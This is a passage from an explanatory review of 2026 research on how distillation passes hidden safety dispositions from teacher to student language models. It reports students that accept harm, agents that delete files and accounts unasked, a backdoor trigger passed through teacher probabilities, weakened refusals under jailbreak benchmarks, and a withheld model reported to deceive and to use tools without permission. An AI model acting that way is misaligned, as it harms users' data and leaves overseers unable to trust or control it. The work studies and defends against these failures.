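Each teacher answered 16,364 science, technology, engineering and mathematics questions from two public collections. Tang and Yen kept a question only if every version of the model, including the formatting control, had answered it correctly at least once. That left 6,943 questions, each with one correct answer from the original model, one from the harm-accepting teacher and one from the harm-avoiding teacher. The answers reason step by step and average about 550 tokens. They contain no harmful requests or refusals, so a content filter would have removed little, and an accuracy check would have passed all three sets.

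The students were Qwen2.5-7B, IBM's Granite-4.1-8B and Mistral's Ministral-8B. Qwen2.5-7B and the teacher come from the same company and share almost all of their vocabulary, so Qwen2.5-7B is a weaker test of transfer between model families than the other two. Tang and Yen trained a separate copy of each student on each set of answers and repeated the procedure with teachers made from Mistral-Small-3.2-24B.

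The table gives harm avoidance in percent. The gap is the difference between the last two students in each row, calculated before rounding.

| Teacher family | Student | Before distillation | Taught by the original | Taught by the harm-accepting teacher | Taught by the harm-avoiding teacher | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3 | 45.6 | 31.0 | 58.7 | 27.7 |
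| Qwen3-32B | Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1 | 44.7 | 28.0 | 51.5 | 23.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | Ministral-8B | 14.0 | 25.0 | 18.9 | 34.2 | 15.2 |
| Mistral-Small | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3 | 26.6 | 30.8 | 44.3 | 13.6 |
| Mistral-Small | Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1 | 31.0 | 30.3 | 30.7 | 0.3 |
| Mistral-Small | Ministral-8B | 14.0 | 11.3 | 10.4 | 16.4 | 6.0 |

With the Qwen3-32B teachers, the two versions of each of the three students ranked in the same order as their teachers. The teachers were 31.4 points apart, so Qwen2.5-7B reproduced nearly nine tenths of the difference and Ministral-8B about half. Tang and Yen repeated the training of Qwen2.5-7B and Granite-4.1-8B with two more random seeds. The gaps were 18.7 and 23.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B, and 18.6 and 16.7 for Granite. The effect appeared in every run, but the first run gave the largest gap for both students, so the three-run averages of 23 and 20 points are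 better estimates than the 27.7 and 23.5 in the table.

The students' arguments also differed. In the delivery scenario, both Granite students listed the same benefits and risks. The student of the harm-accepting teacher judged the risk acceptable because other firms already took it, while the student of the harm-avoiding teacher chose the slower routes, citing a duty to minimise harm.

However, the harm-accepting Qwen teacher did not make any student significantly more willing to accept harm than before distillation, and Ministral-8B became significantly less willing. Distillation from the original Qwen3-32B raised harm avoidance by 10 to 21 points in all three students, but the harm-accepting teacher's students lacked most or all of that gain. A developer who compared such a student only with its pre-distillation version would have seen no significant decline and might have missed the problem.

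The harm-avoiding students were also more cautious in the control scenarios, where only property was at stake. Qwen2.5-7B took the practical option in 93.5% of these scenarios before distillation and in 85.4% after learning from the harm-avoiding teacher. Tang and Yen therefore describe the effect as a change in how the student trades safety against its goals, which is more accurate than calling one student safer.

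The Mistral teachers had much less influence, although they were 26.8 points apart. Ministral-8B reproduced less than a quarter of the difference, even though it comes from the same company as these teachers, and Granite reproduced almost none. Tang and Yen did not isolate the cause, so nobody can yet predict which teacher-student pairs are at risk.

Unaltered teachers also changed the students, which matters because a developer normally would not alter a teacher on purpose, as Tang and Yen did. Qwen2.5-7B's harm avoidance fell from 35.3% to 26.6%, a significant drop, after it learned from the original Mistral-Small, even though that teacher scored 36.8%. So ordinary distillation can shift this propensity by several points, and the teacher's score doesn't reliably predict the direction.

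Refusal tests on the students would not have shown the difference either. Qwen2.5-7B complied with 20.5% of HarmBench requests after learning from the harm-accepting teacher, 22.0% after the harm-avoiding one and 21.0% after the original. On both refusal benchmarks, the ranking of the three teachers varied from student to student.

### Why science answers may carry more than numbers

Blank and colleagues, who explain subliminal learning as the copying of a steering vector, also tried to pass animal preferences between Qwen and OLMo, another open model, through number sequences, but this failed in both directions. After training on numbers from an OLMo teacher that preferred cats, Qwen students named cats in 1.2% of answers, compared with 2.0% for the original Qwen.

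*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Angela Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) did find transfer between model families, but it was weak. The study used much smaller models, Pythia with 160 million weights and OLMo with about a billion. It trained thousands of students on number sequences and counted how many named the teacher's animal more readily than every control student. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students passed this test, with a median gain of 35.3 points in the probability of naming the animal. Between Pythia and OLMo, 14% passed, with a median gain of 2.5 points. Transfer therefore doesn't require shared starting weights, but it is much stronger and more common with them.

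These results probably differ from Tang and Yen's partly because of the data. A worked answer of 550 tokens gives a teacher many more choices of wording than a list of ten numbers does, and more of those choices can affect what a different model learns. Tang and colleagues note that earlier reports of transfer between families mostly used natural-language text. A model trained to discount small risks might also explain physics with slightly different emphases and qualifications, which no safety filter checks for, but nobody has shown that this happened here.

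### Masking, rewriting and later preference training

Tang and Yen first looked for the signal in divergence tokens, the positions where the two teachers would choose different next words. These made up about 2% of the text. The 40 most common in each teacher's answers were mostly function words, punctuation and formatting symbols, and none related to harm or safety. Some words diverged often in one teacher's answers and never in the other's. For example, "How" was a divergence token in 35% of its appearances in the harm-accepting teacher's answers and in none of the other teacher's.

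They then trained new students with these positions left out of the loss. As a control, they trained others with the same number of randomly chosen positions left out.

| Gap in harm avoidance, in points | Qwen2.5-7B | Granite-4.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing left out | 27.7 | 23.5 |
| Random positions left out | 27.1 | 26.1 |
| Divergence tokens left out | 19.6 | 9.5 |

Masking closed more than half of the gap for Granite and less than a third of it for Qwen2.5-7B, without a significant loss of accuracy on held-out questions. The Qwen2.5-7B result is weak evidence that masking does anything, because the gap with masking was 19.6 points, and the gap without it ranged from 18.7 to 27.7 points across random seeds. Almost all of the change also came from the harm-avoiding student, whose score fell by 7 points. The harm-accepting student, which is the one a developer would want to repair, went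 from 31.0% to 31.7%. Masking also requires a second, opposite teacher, which a developer who doesn't suspect a problem won't have.

Rewriting the answers seems a more practical defence because it needs no second teacher. Tang and Yen had each of the three small models, before any distillation, paraphrase all the answers while keeping the final result, then trained students on the paraphrases. In all nine combinations of rewriter and student, the student of the harm-avoiding teacher still avoided harm significantly more often than the student of the harm-accepting one. The gap was 3.7 points when Ministral-8B was both rewriter and student, and 26.5 points when Granite was the rewriter and Qwen2.5-7B the student. When Qwen2.5-7B was the rewriter, about two thirds of the words at divergence positions were still divergence tokens in the paraphrase, compared with 6 to 12% of randomly chosen words.

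The rewriter can also shift the student. Qwen2.5-7B was trained on rewritten answers from the original, unaltered teacher. Its harm avoidance fell 14.5 points from its starting level when Ministral-8B rewrote the answers and rose 18.6 points when Granite did. A developer who uses a second model to clean the data has in effect added a second teacher and would need to assess it too.

In the third attempt, Tang and Yen followed distillation with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely. They took 5,000 pairs from a public dataset on safety, with the safer answer preferred.

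| Student and teacher | Harm avoidance before | Harm avoidance after | HarmBench compliance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 45.6% | 52.1% | 7.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, harm-accepting | 31.0% | 39.3% | 4.0% |
| Granite-4.1-8B, original | 44.7% | 72.5% | 0.5% |
| Granite-4.1-8B, harm-accepting | 28.0% | 65.5% | 0.5% |

Every student improved on both measures, but the difference between students of different teachers only shrank, from 14.6 to 12.8 points in Qwen2.5-7B and from 16.6 to 7.0 in Granite. The Qwen2.5-7B student with the harm-accepting teacher now complied with fewer harmful requests than the other Qwen2.5-7B student but still chose to protect people less often, so a refusal test alone would have ranked the two in the wrong order. Preference pairs written in the style of ManagerBench left similar differences, 15 points in Qwen2.5-7B and 8 in Granite.

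Ordinary fine-tuning on safe answers from the same collection reduced harm avoidance to between 3% and 8% in all four students, raised HarmBench compliance to 60% or more, and sharply lowered accuracy on held-out science questions. Training on a data set labeled as safety data evidently doesn't guarantee a safer model, so a developer would need to test the student again after the repair.

Replacing some of the data worked better. When half of the harm-accepting teacher's answers were replaced with the original model's, Qwen2.5-7B was statistically indistinguishable from a student trained only on the original's answers. Granite reached that point when three quarters were replaced. This helps someone who trains on several teachers and suspects one of them, but not a developer who has only one teacher.

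### Students that saw only the teacher's scores

The students described so far all trained on text from a teacher. Tang and Yen also tried on-policy distillation, where the student trains on its own text. Qwen2.5-7B and Granite answered the same 6,943 questions, and one of the three Qwen3-32B versions scored each token of their answers. Granite divides text into tokens differently from the teacher, so Tang and Yen compared its probabilities with the teacher's over stretches of text whose boundaries matched in both models.

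| Harm avoidance of the student | Scored by the original | Scored by the harm-accepting teacher | Scored by the harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.5% | 28.4% | 35.8% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 39.5% | 33.4% | 42.5% |

These figures are averages over three seeds, and the harm-accepting teacher's student scored lower than the harm-avoiding teacher's with every seed. The gaps of 7 and 9 points are a third to a half of the average gaps from written answers. Tang and Yen tried only one group of training settings and did not tune them, so the size of the gaps may change with other settings. When the students answered without reasoning first, the order was the same in all six runs, but one of the three Qwen2.5-7B differences was far from significant. Granite also did not improve on the held-out science questions, so in that model the scores transferred the disposition without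 the skill.

The same route can pass on broader misbehaviour when teacher and student share a base model. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned teachers to give harmful responses in one narrow area, such as medical advice, then trained students on harmless everyday requests. In the paper's tests, the original Llama-3.1-8B gave coherent but misaligned responses 6.7% of the time, and the teachers did so 83.3% of the time.

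| How the student learned | Misaligned after everyday requests | Misaligned after maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| From the teacher's written answers | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| From the teacher's scores on the student's answers | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| From the teacher's full probabilities on its own answers | 71.5% | 31.8% |

In this experiment, training on the scores alone did more damage than training on the teacher's filtered text. Tang and Yen found the reverse, and the difference may be because the student here started from the teacher's own weights. Maths problems passed on much less to the student than everyday requests did, even with more than six times as many examples. If the same holds between model families, Tang and Yen's science questions may have passed on less than a general set of prompts would have.

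Filtering the student's own text did not help either. Askin and colleagues deleted the student's misaligned samples before each update, which removed 15 to 20% of the samples, but the student became as misaligned as it did without filtering. With any of the three methods, an aligned teacher brought misaligned students almost back to the original model's level of alignment. What the student learns depends mainly on the teacher, so assessing the teacher on the relevant behaviour is more useful than inspecting the data.

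But two teachers with the same result on an assessment could affect their students quite differently. Tang and colleagues trained Pythia models on synthetic documents to prefer an animal, then used these models as teachers to score students' text. When they moved the statements of preference from the end of each document to the beginning, the teacher was about as biased as before, but its students picked up substantially less of the preference.

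### Agents that learned to delete things

Choosing between two written options is quite different from doing harm. Simhi and colleagues used the two-option format to force a clear decision, and they warn that their scenarios are not exhaustive. They also found that adding a sentence stressing the goal's importance lowered some models' safety scores by more than ten points, so a harm avoidance score applies only to the wording used to measure it.

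Tang and Yen made a partial check with PropensityBench, which tests whether a model uses a harmful, forbidden tool when the permitted one keeps failing. In scenarios where Granite used any tool, it used the harmful one 74.7% of the time after learning from the harm-accepting teacher and 68.1% after learning from the harm-avoiding one. For Qwen2.5-7B the figures were 30.6% and 25.5%. Qwen2.5-7B called a tool in 99% of scenarios before distillation, but the two students did so in only 37% and 17%, so much of their apparent restraint may be a loss of ability to use tools. The difference between the Granite students nearly disappears if unfinished scenarios count as failures.

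Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, tested actions more directly. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 150 tasks where deleting a file or account was the right response, until it deleted things by habit. This teacher then wrote 400 short plans for safe tasks, such as logging test results. A filter removed every plan that named a destructive tool or used any of 25 kinds of word, including "remove", "wipe" and "clean". They trained the student, a fresh copy of Llama-3.1-8B, on the remaining plans, about 145 on average and roughly 1,600 words in all.

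Fine-tuning on short plans might by itself make a model act hastily. To measure this effect, Dang and colleagues trained a control student on plans from a teacher that had learned the same 150 tasks with every destructive tool replaced by a reversible one. They then gave the models 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where they could delete something but nobody had asked them to.

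| Llama-3.1-8B | Chose a destructive action first, single plan | Destroyed something, several turns with working tools |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| Control student | 6.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the deleting teacher | 35.5% | 33.9% |

The second column of results matters more for an alignment assessment because the simulated tools actually ran in those tests, and the model could look things up before acting. The student of the deleting teacher was about three times as likely as the control student to destroy something.

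The results varied widely between runs. In the single-plan test, the three students of the deleting teacher chose destruction first on 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8% of tasks. Dang and colleagues report that their first evaluation, on only 20 tasks, showed larger effects. They also tested the student on TerminalBench, a set of realistic command-line tasks, where it gave files unsafe permissions first in 2 of 26 cases. They do not base their claim on that result.

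The habit also transferred from Llama to Qwen2.5-7B, though less clearly. The Qwen student chose destruction first on 25.5% of tasks, compared with 16.2% for the original Qwen, but one of its three runs fell well below the original. When teacher and student were both Qwen2.5 models with 32 billion weights, the rate rose from 6.6% to 22.8%. No experiment used a larger student, so the results provide little evidence about distillation into models near the frontier.

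A second check of the data, using an AI auditor, found one bad plan among 1,200. Students trained without that plan were no less destructive, averaging 41.8%. The filter itself may have helped to pass on the habit. It removed between 39% and 84% of the deleting teacher's plans and almost none of the control teacher's, so the selection of surviving tasks could carry information even if no single plan looked suspicious. Dang and colleagues can't say whether this is how the habit passed to students. At 14 and 32 billion weights, the filter kept most of the plans and students still picked up the habit, so heavy filtering isn't necessary for that to happen.

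The students still obeyed explicit prohibitions. On 20 tasks whose prompts forbade destruction, for example because an account was under a legal hold, they destroyed something in 0 to 3% of trials in all but one condition, where the rate was 14.1%. A developer who tested only whether a student respects stated restrictions would probably have passed these models, and users would have encountered the destructive behavior in tasks where the prompt didn't forbid it.

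## Students of safety-trained teachers that refused fewer harmful requests

In the distillation experiments described so far, researchers deliberately gave the teacher an unwanted trait and checked whether the student acquired it. Developers usually start with a teacher that has had careful safety training and hope the student will be about as safe. Several 2026 studies tested this with ordinary teachers. The students were chat models that already had some safety training, and many refused fewer harmful requests after distillation than before.

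### Harmless instructions that weakened refusals

*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) used three teacher-student pairs of chat models, each from a single family: Llama (8 and 3 billion weights), Gemma 2 (9 and 2 billion) and Qwen2.5 (7 and 3 billion). The students were trained on Dolly, a public set of about 15,000 ordinary instructions with reference answers. Half of the training loss pushed the student towards the reference answer, and the other half was the divergence between the student's probabilities and the teacher's.

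They formatted the data in two ways, with the student's chat template, which includes turn markers, and as plain text. They tested every student with the chat template because people normally run these models that way. The table gives attack success rates in percent on two benchmarks of harmful requests. The last column shows students trained on the reference answers alone, with no teacher.

| Student and benchmark | Before | Distilled, plain text | Distilled, chat template | No teacher, chat template |
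|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 27.4 | 30.9 | 28.7 |
| Llama, HarmBench | 12.2 | 29.8 | 39.8 | 22.5 |
| Gemma, SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 19.2 | 51.4 | 53.2 |
| Gemma, HarmBench | 11.6 | 14.3 | 19.6 | 13.3 |
| Qwen, SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 34.9 | 41.0 | 41.7 |
| Qwen, HarmBench | 17.7 | 17.8 | 30.8 | 31.9 |

With the chat template, all three students gave harmful answers more often on both HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. The largest increase was 35.32 points, for the Gemma student on SORRY-Bench. The increases on AdvBench and JailbreakBench were smaller, from 1.5 to 8.25 points. The Llama student's rate of harmful answers rose from 3% to 5% on AdvBench but more than tripled on HarmBench, so a developer who tested it only on AdvBench would have seen just the smaller increase.

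Training on plain text weakened refusals less. Qwen hardly changed, and Gemma got only 3.14 points worse on SORRY-Bench, although Llama still got 17.63 points worse on HarmBench. Budathoki and colleagues suggest that safety training ties refusal to the markers of a conversation, and that training on thousands of helpful replies in the same format weakens this association. They recommend training on plain text and deploying with the chat template.

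That advice depends on users keeping the template. When the researchers ran SORRY-Bench on all the models without it, the students trained on plain text gave harmful answers 13 to 21 percentage points more often than the original models. Some of the harmful behavior apparently now appeared in the format used in training. Mixing the formats is not a clear solution either. With half of the examples in each format, Gemma got nearly all of the gain in instruction-following, but its rate of harmful answers on SORRY-Bench was 38.9%, about twice the plain-text rate.

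Budathoki and colleagues also varied the teacher's prompt format separately from the student's, for Llama and Gemma. They conclude that the student's template is the main cause of the damage, but their results fit that conclusion poorly. On HarmBench, Llama's rate rose most when the two formats matched, by 27.6 points when both models used the chat template and by 17.6 when neither did. It rose by 1.3 points when only the student used the template and fell by 0.7 when only the teacher did. Perhaps a student learns less from a teacher that reads a different format, in which case mismatching the formats would protect refusals partly by making the distillation less effective.

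Distillation with the chat template also changed the models internally. It turned the refusal direction by about 58 degrees in Gemma, 57 in Qwen and 41 in Llama, compared with at most about 14 degrees in Kadadekar's quantized builds. In Gemma, the distance between harmful and harmless prompts along that direction also fell by more than half. After distillation on plain text, the direction and the distance stayed close to the original in all three models, even though the Llama student's HarmBench rate had risen from 12.2% to 29.8%. An intact refusal direction is therefore no better as evidence about a student than about a quantized build.

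### Faults that did not come from the teacher

The last column of the table shows the loss from training on the reference answers alone, without a teacher. Gemma on SORRY-Bench and Qwen on both benchmarks did slightly worse after this training than after distillation. The teacher mattered more for Llama, whose HarmBench rate on plain text was 12.2% with the reference answers alone and 29.8% when the teacher's probabilities were added.

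For two of the three model families, most of the drop in refusals came from further training on harmless chat, which no assessment of the teacher could have revealed. Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a chat model's safety. Distillation is a kind of fine-tuning, so it carries the same risk regardless of the teacher.

Some of the benefits of distillation may come from the extra training rather than from the teacher. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, trained more than 4,000 networks on images, sound and short pieces of text. Some students learned from a fake teacher that gave every answer the same probability, and these students often had the best accuracy. Where a real teacher clearly influenced its student, their agreement rose more on inputs the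 teacher got wrong than on inputs it got right. Part of this may be a ceiling effect, since networks trained separately already agree on most of the easy inputs. These networks are far simpler than chat models, so the result is only a reason to check whether a chat model's student has copied its teacher's mistakes.

Besides reducing refusals, training on a narrow task can cause broad misbehaviour, which is called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models fine-tuned to write insecure code became misaligned in unrelated conversations, in some versions only when a trigger was present. It also happens in small models. The Llama-3.1-8B teachers that Askin and colleagues trained on harmful answers in one narrow area gave misaligned answers most of the time. Even if an assessment had correctly found no problems in the original Llama, applying its result to these teachers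 would have been badly wrong.

A student could also develop emergent misalignment if its transfer corpus were narrow and flawed. A well-behaved teacher should seldom write harmful medical advice, but it could still write insecure code by mistake. None of the studies in this section tested that case. They measured refusal and jailbreaks, and a loss of refusal is a less serious failure than emergent misalignment.

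### Refusals copied from o1-mini

In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to teach student models directly to refuse harmful requests in multiple languages. Safety training is mostly in English, and translating a harmful request into another language often gets past it. The researchers sent 28,190 prompts in ten languages, from the XSafety collection, to OpenAI's o1-mini, then trained Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B on its replies. The training used only the text of the replies because OpenAI does not expose o1-mini's token probabilities.

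The test was MultiJail, which has 3,150 harmful prompts in ten languages. Six of the languages were not in the training data. GPT-4o labelled each reply safe, unsafe or invalid (incoherent or irrelevant). Of 300 replies that people also labelled, GPT-4o marked 150 as unsafe and people marked 136, so GPT-4o was slightly stricter. The teacher gave unsafe replies to 3.1% of the prompts.

| Unsafe replies on MultiJail, % | Before | After training on all of o1-mini's replies | After training on its simple refusals only |
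|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 |

Every student gave unsafe replies more often after distillation. Averaged across several random seeds, Gemma's rate rose to 19.7% and Qwen's to 8.6%, both statistically significant increases, while Llama's small rise was not significant. Gemma went from nearly as safe as its teacher to about seven times as likely to give an unsafe reply. Training all of Gemma's weights instead of a LoRA add-on gave a similar rate, 19.8%, so LoRA did not cause the increase. The rate also rose in larger students, by 8.4 percentage points for Llama-2-13B, 6.8 for Gemma-3-12B and 0.9 for Qwen3-14B.

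Zhang and colleagues think borderline examples were a main cause. In many of its replies, o1-mini engaged with the request without saying anything dangerous. It answered multiple-choice questions about safe and unsafe behaviour, discussed contested history, and steered role-play away from harm. Another model classed 33.1% of the replies as borderline in this sense and 57.2% as simple refusals. To write a good borderline reply, a model has to judge how far it can go. A student trained only on the finished replies may learn to engage with harmful-looking requests without learning where to stop.

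The results of training on the simple refusals alone support this. Llama and Qwen ended up safer than before, and Gemma's rise was less than half as large. But the smaller set held only about 16,000 examples, so these students also had less training. A run on a random selection of the same size would show how much of the improvement came from dropping the borderline replies. A student trained only on refusals may also turn down harmless requests, which a jailbreak test can't detect. Dropping the borderline replies also didn't prevent the loss of other abilities. Llama's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 70.4% to 62.6% with all the replies and to 61.5% with the simple refusals.

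Zhang and colleagues offer two other explanations, which they did not test separately. Distillation may magnify small weaknesses in the teacher, such as o1-mini's failures on 3.1% of prompts. Narrow training may also make the student lose some of its earlier safety training along with its maths ability.

In Swahili, part of Qwen's apparent safety was an inability to answer coherently. Before distillation, 87% of its replies to Swahili prompts were invalid. Afterwards it wrote coherent Swahili more often, and its unsafe replies rose by about as much as its invalid ones fell. A low escape rate in a sandbox test is ambiguous in the same way, because a weak model may be unable to find a way out. Llama's unsafe replies, by contrast, fell by about 3 percentage points in Swahili and Javanese.

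### Teaching the student to reason about safety

The o1-mini students copied conclusions without the reasoning that led to them. Deliberative alignment, a method from OpenAI, tries to teach the reasoning too. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, studied what happens when a small model learns this from a larger one, in four steps:

1. The teacher receives a prompt together with the written safety policy for that kind of request, and reasons about the policy before it answers.
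2. The researchers delete the policy and keep the prompt, the reasoning and the answer. The student therefore has to learn the policy from how the teacher applies it.
3. A safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, filters the results.
4. The student trains on the examples that remain. A further round of reinforcement learning, with the same classifier supplying the reward, can follow.

The experiments used seven teachers with 1.5 to 70 billion weights and six students with 0.5 to 14 billion. The table shows attack success rates, in percent, for five of the students and three of the teachers on WildJailbreak, a set of 2,000 jailbreak prompts. The 8- and 70-billion-weight teachers are Llama models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and QwQ-32B is a reasoning model from Alibaba.

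| Student | Before | Taught by the 8B model | Taught by the 70B model | Taught by QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 48.1 | 11.6 | 13.7 | 37.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 51.1 | 26.5 | 18.8 | 67.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 18.7 | 11.0 | 47.3 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.8 | 25.0 | 28.6 | 35.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 35.4 | 9.8 | 19.3 | 54.2 |

Distillation made the student safer in eight of these 15 pairs, sometimes by a large margin. In the other seven, the student complied with harmful requests more often, though for Qwen2.5-7B with the 8B teacher the difference was only 0.2 points. The teacher's own safety did not reliably predict the student's. Larger teachers wrote fewer harmful answers to the training prompts, yet the 70B teacher more than doubled Llama-3.2-1B's rate of compliance, while the 8B teacher lowered it. Smaller teachers could also leave a student worse at math, as with Qwen2.5-14B,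 which scored 44% on GSM8K with a 1.5-billion-weight teacher and 87% with a 32-billion-weight one.

The result also depends on the attack. Pathmanathan and Huang ran PAIR, in which another model keeps rewriting its jailbreak in response to the target's replies. PAIR succeeded against Qwen2.5-7B 68% of the time before distillation and 18% after distillation from a 70B teacher. On WildJailbreak's fixed prompts, the same student did slightly worse after distillation, as the table shows. A developer who reported only one of these tests could therefore make distillation look either helpful or harmful.

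### Where the unsafe answers came from

The distilled students were inconsistently safe. When Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight replies to each prompt, many of the prompts that had first produced an unsafe answer produced a safe one more than half the time. They also compared each student with the same model before distillation, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two models' probabilities, averaged over the reply, and the cosine similarity between their activations at the reply's last token. By both measures, the two models were more alike on unsafe replies than on safe ones. They conclude that the student keeps its original unsafe tendencies beneath the new reasoning.

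A simpler reading of the same data is that a reply's similarity to the old model may show whether the new training took effect on that prompt, even if the old model had no particular disposition to misbehave. After distillation, safe replies tend to include the policy reasoning that the student has just learned, which the old model never wrote. A reply without that reasoning will therefore look more like the old model, whatever its cause.

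On either reading, the measure can help to choose a better answer. The proposed fix samples eight replies and returns the one least like the old model:

chosen reply = the r with the smallest cos( h_new(r), h_old(r) )

Here h is the activation vector at the last token in the twelfth layer of each model. Suppose a student answers a prompt safely 60% of the time. The chance that all eight replies are unsafe is 0.4 to the power of 8, or about 0.07%, so the result depends almost entirely on whether a safe reply is picked.

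Averaged over all 42 pairs, this cut attack success by 28.2% on DAN (another set of jailbreak prompts), 31.3% on WildJailbreak and 35.4% on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of plainly harmful requests. These are relative reductions, so a rate of 20% would fall to about 14%. After the reinforcement learning stage, the reductions were 21.9%, 35.3% and 48.0%. Before that stage, scores fell by 7.6% on GSM8K and 11.4% on general knowledge questions, though Pathmanathan and Huang call the loss of ability minimal. Choosing the best layer separately for each model and benchmark gave larger gains, which they treat as an upper bound because a developer would not know the best layer in advance.

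Results varied a lot around the averages. With a teacher of 14 billion weights, Qwen2.5-14B's rate on StrongREJECT fell from 11.8% to 1.5% and its maths score barely changed. With the same teacher, Llama-3.2-1B got worse on WildJailbreak, from 44.1% to 49.1%, and its maths score dropped from 31.1% to 13.9%. The method also requires generating eight replies and running the old model alongside the new one, which removes much of the saving that made a small student attractive.

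### Properties that pass through text and properties that need probabilities

The o1-mini students learned only from text, while the Dolly students also learned from their teachers' probabilities. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) report that this difference determines which of a teacher's properties reach its student. They fine-tuned some teachers on exam questions and gave others a backdoor, a hidden rule that made them refuse any request containing a certain trigger. The students learned from number sequences or from answers to Dolly questions, using either the teacher's text or its probabilities. The teachers were Qwen3-1.7B and a 4-billion-weight Gemma, and half of the students were smaller than their teachers.

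Students also gained exam knowledge from text their teachers generated. On GPQA, a hard science exam, students trained on their teacher's answers to Dolly prompts rose from 26.25% to 31.06% on average. This is weak evidence, because the students started near the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The results on ARC-Challenge, an easier science exam, are more convincing. Qwen3-0.6B rose from 50.0% to 56.3% after training on number sequences from a teacher that had studied ARC questions, and fell to 47.4% after training on sequences from a teacher that had not. Most of the experiments used a single random seed.

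The teachers refused nearly every request that contained a trigger, but students that learned from text hardly picked up this backdoor. Averaged over four triggers, these students refused 1.72% of such requests, slightly less than the untouched models, which refused 2.19%. Students that learned from probabilities refused 20.47%. The highest rate was 85.5%, for a student the same size as its teacher with a trigger built from common words. A smaller Gemma student reached 56.5% with that trigger.

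A backdoor affects the teacher's text only when its trigger appears, and the training prompts rarely contained a trigger. The teacher's output probabilities contain more information than its text, because they include the likely words it didn't choose. A student trained on them could learn a hidden rule that no reader of the training data would find.

The students reworded their teacher's refusals, so a search for the teacher's exact sentence found no transfer in any student, even the one that refused 85.5% of the time. A tester looking for a teacher's known bad output in a student needs to judge the meaning of the replies, not just match strings.

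Ordinary refusal is conditional too, since a model should refuse only harmful requests. By the same logic, a teacher's answers to harmless questions would teach a student little about when to refuse. Mansurov and colleagues did not test that, and König's experiments suggest otherwise in one case, where weakened refusal passed through harmless answers to students with the same base model. Training on the teacher's probabilities doesn't guarantee that good conduct carries over either. The Dolly students were trained that way and still became easier to misuse. Zhang and colleagues also cite a study, then under review, in which distilling with probabilities weakened safety more than distilling with text.

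### Repairing a student after release

Someone who finds such a fault in a released student often can't repeat the distillation, because the transfer corpus is not public. Ordinary preference training is possible, but it may damage what the student learned from its teacher. The repair method that Shubham and colleagues propose needs two things: a small set of paired answers, one good and one bad, and a stand-in corpus of general text. The update is a single step:

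new weights = distilled weights - β (G + λI)⁻¹ g

The gradient g is the direction that makes bad answers more likely relative to good ones, so subtracting it moves the model away from bad answers. G measures how strongly each change in the weights would alter the model's output on the stand-in text. Dividing by G shrinks the changes that would disturb ordinary behaviour. β sets the size of the step, and λ is a small constant that keeps the division stable.

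Suppose a model has two weights and g = (1, 1). The first weight strongly affects ordinary text and has a value of 9 in G, while the second has no effect and a value of 0. With λ = 1, the step is proportional to (1/10, 1), so the second weight moves ten times as far as the first, even though the preference data gave both the same gradient.

In students of 120 million to 1.2 billion weights, the repair improved a score for ethical judgement by 5.3 to 8.6% and one for truthfulness by 1.6 to 6.1%. Perplexity got at most 1.56% worse, and the choice of stand-in text made little difference. However, the scores measure how strongly the model prefers a good answer over a bad one, and an improvement of a few percent may not change what the model writes. In the 760-million-weight GPT-2 student, for example, the truthfulness score went from 6.29 to 5.99, where lower is better. Shubham and colleagues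 also compare each repaired student with the unrepaired one and not with its teacher, so it is unclear how much of the loss from distillation the repair recovered.

They did not test the method on refusal, but it might also work there, since each pair could consist of a refusal and a harmful answer to the same request. Budathoki's Gemma student would be a good test, because distillation raised its rate on SORRY-Bench from 16% to 51%, and a successful repair would have to reverse most of that increase.

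## Cheaper models released beside a larger one

In the distillation experiments, researchers trained each student themselves, so they knew how it was made. People who buy a cheaper model usually don't know whether it was distilled from the larger one. One relevant case is the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI released on 29 September 2026, the day after it abandoned its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol with Astra-like performance on a budget* (Schenck, 2026) reports that Sol was the first 6.1 model to reach the public.

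OpenAI held Astra back largely because of alignment concerns. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra* reports that in internal tests Astra had become better at complex tasks but worse at staying within limits set by users. OpenAI also found problems with deception and with "scope authorization", where the model could continue a task or use outside tools without permission. If a good alignment result for a large model counts in favour of the smaller one beside it, this bad result should have counted against Sol.

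### What OpenAI tested on Sol itself

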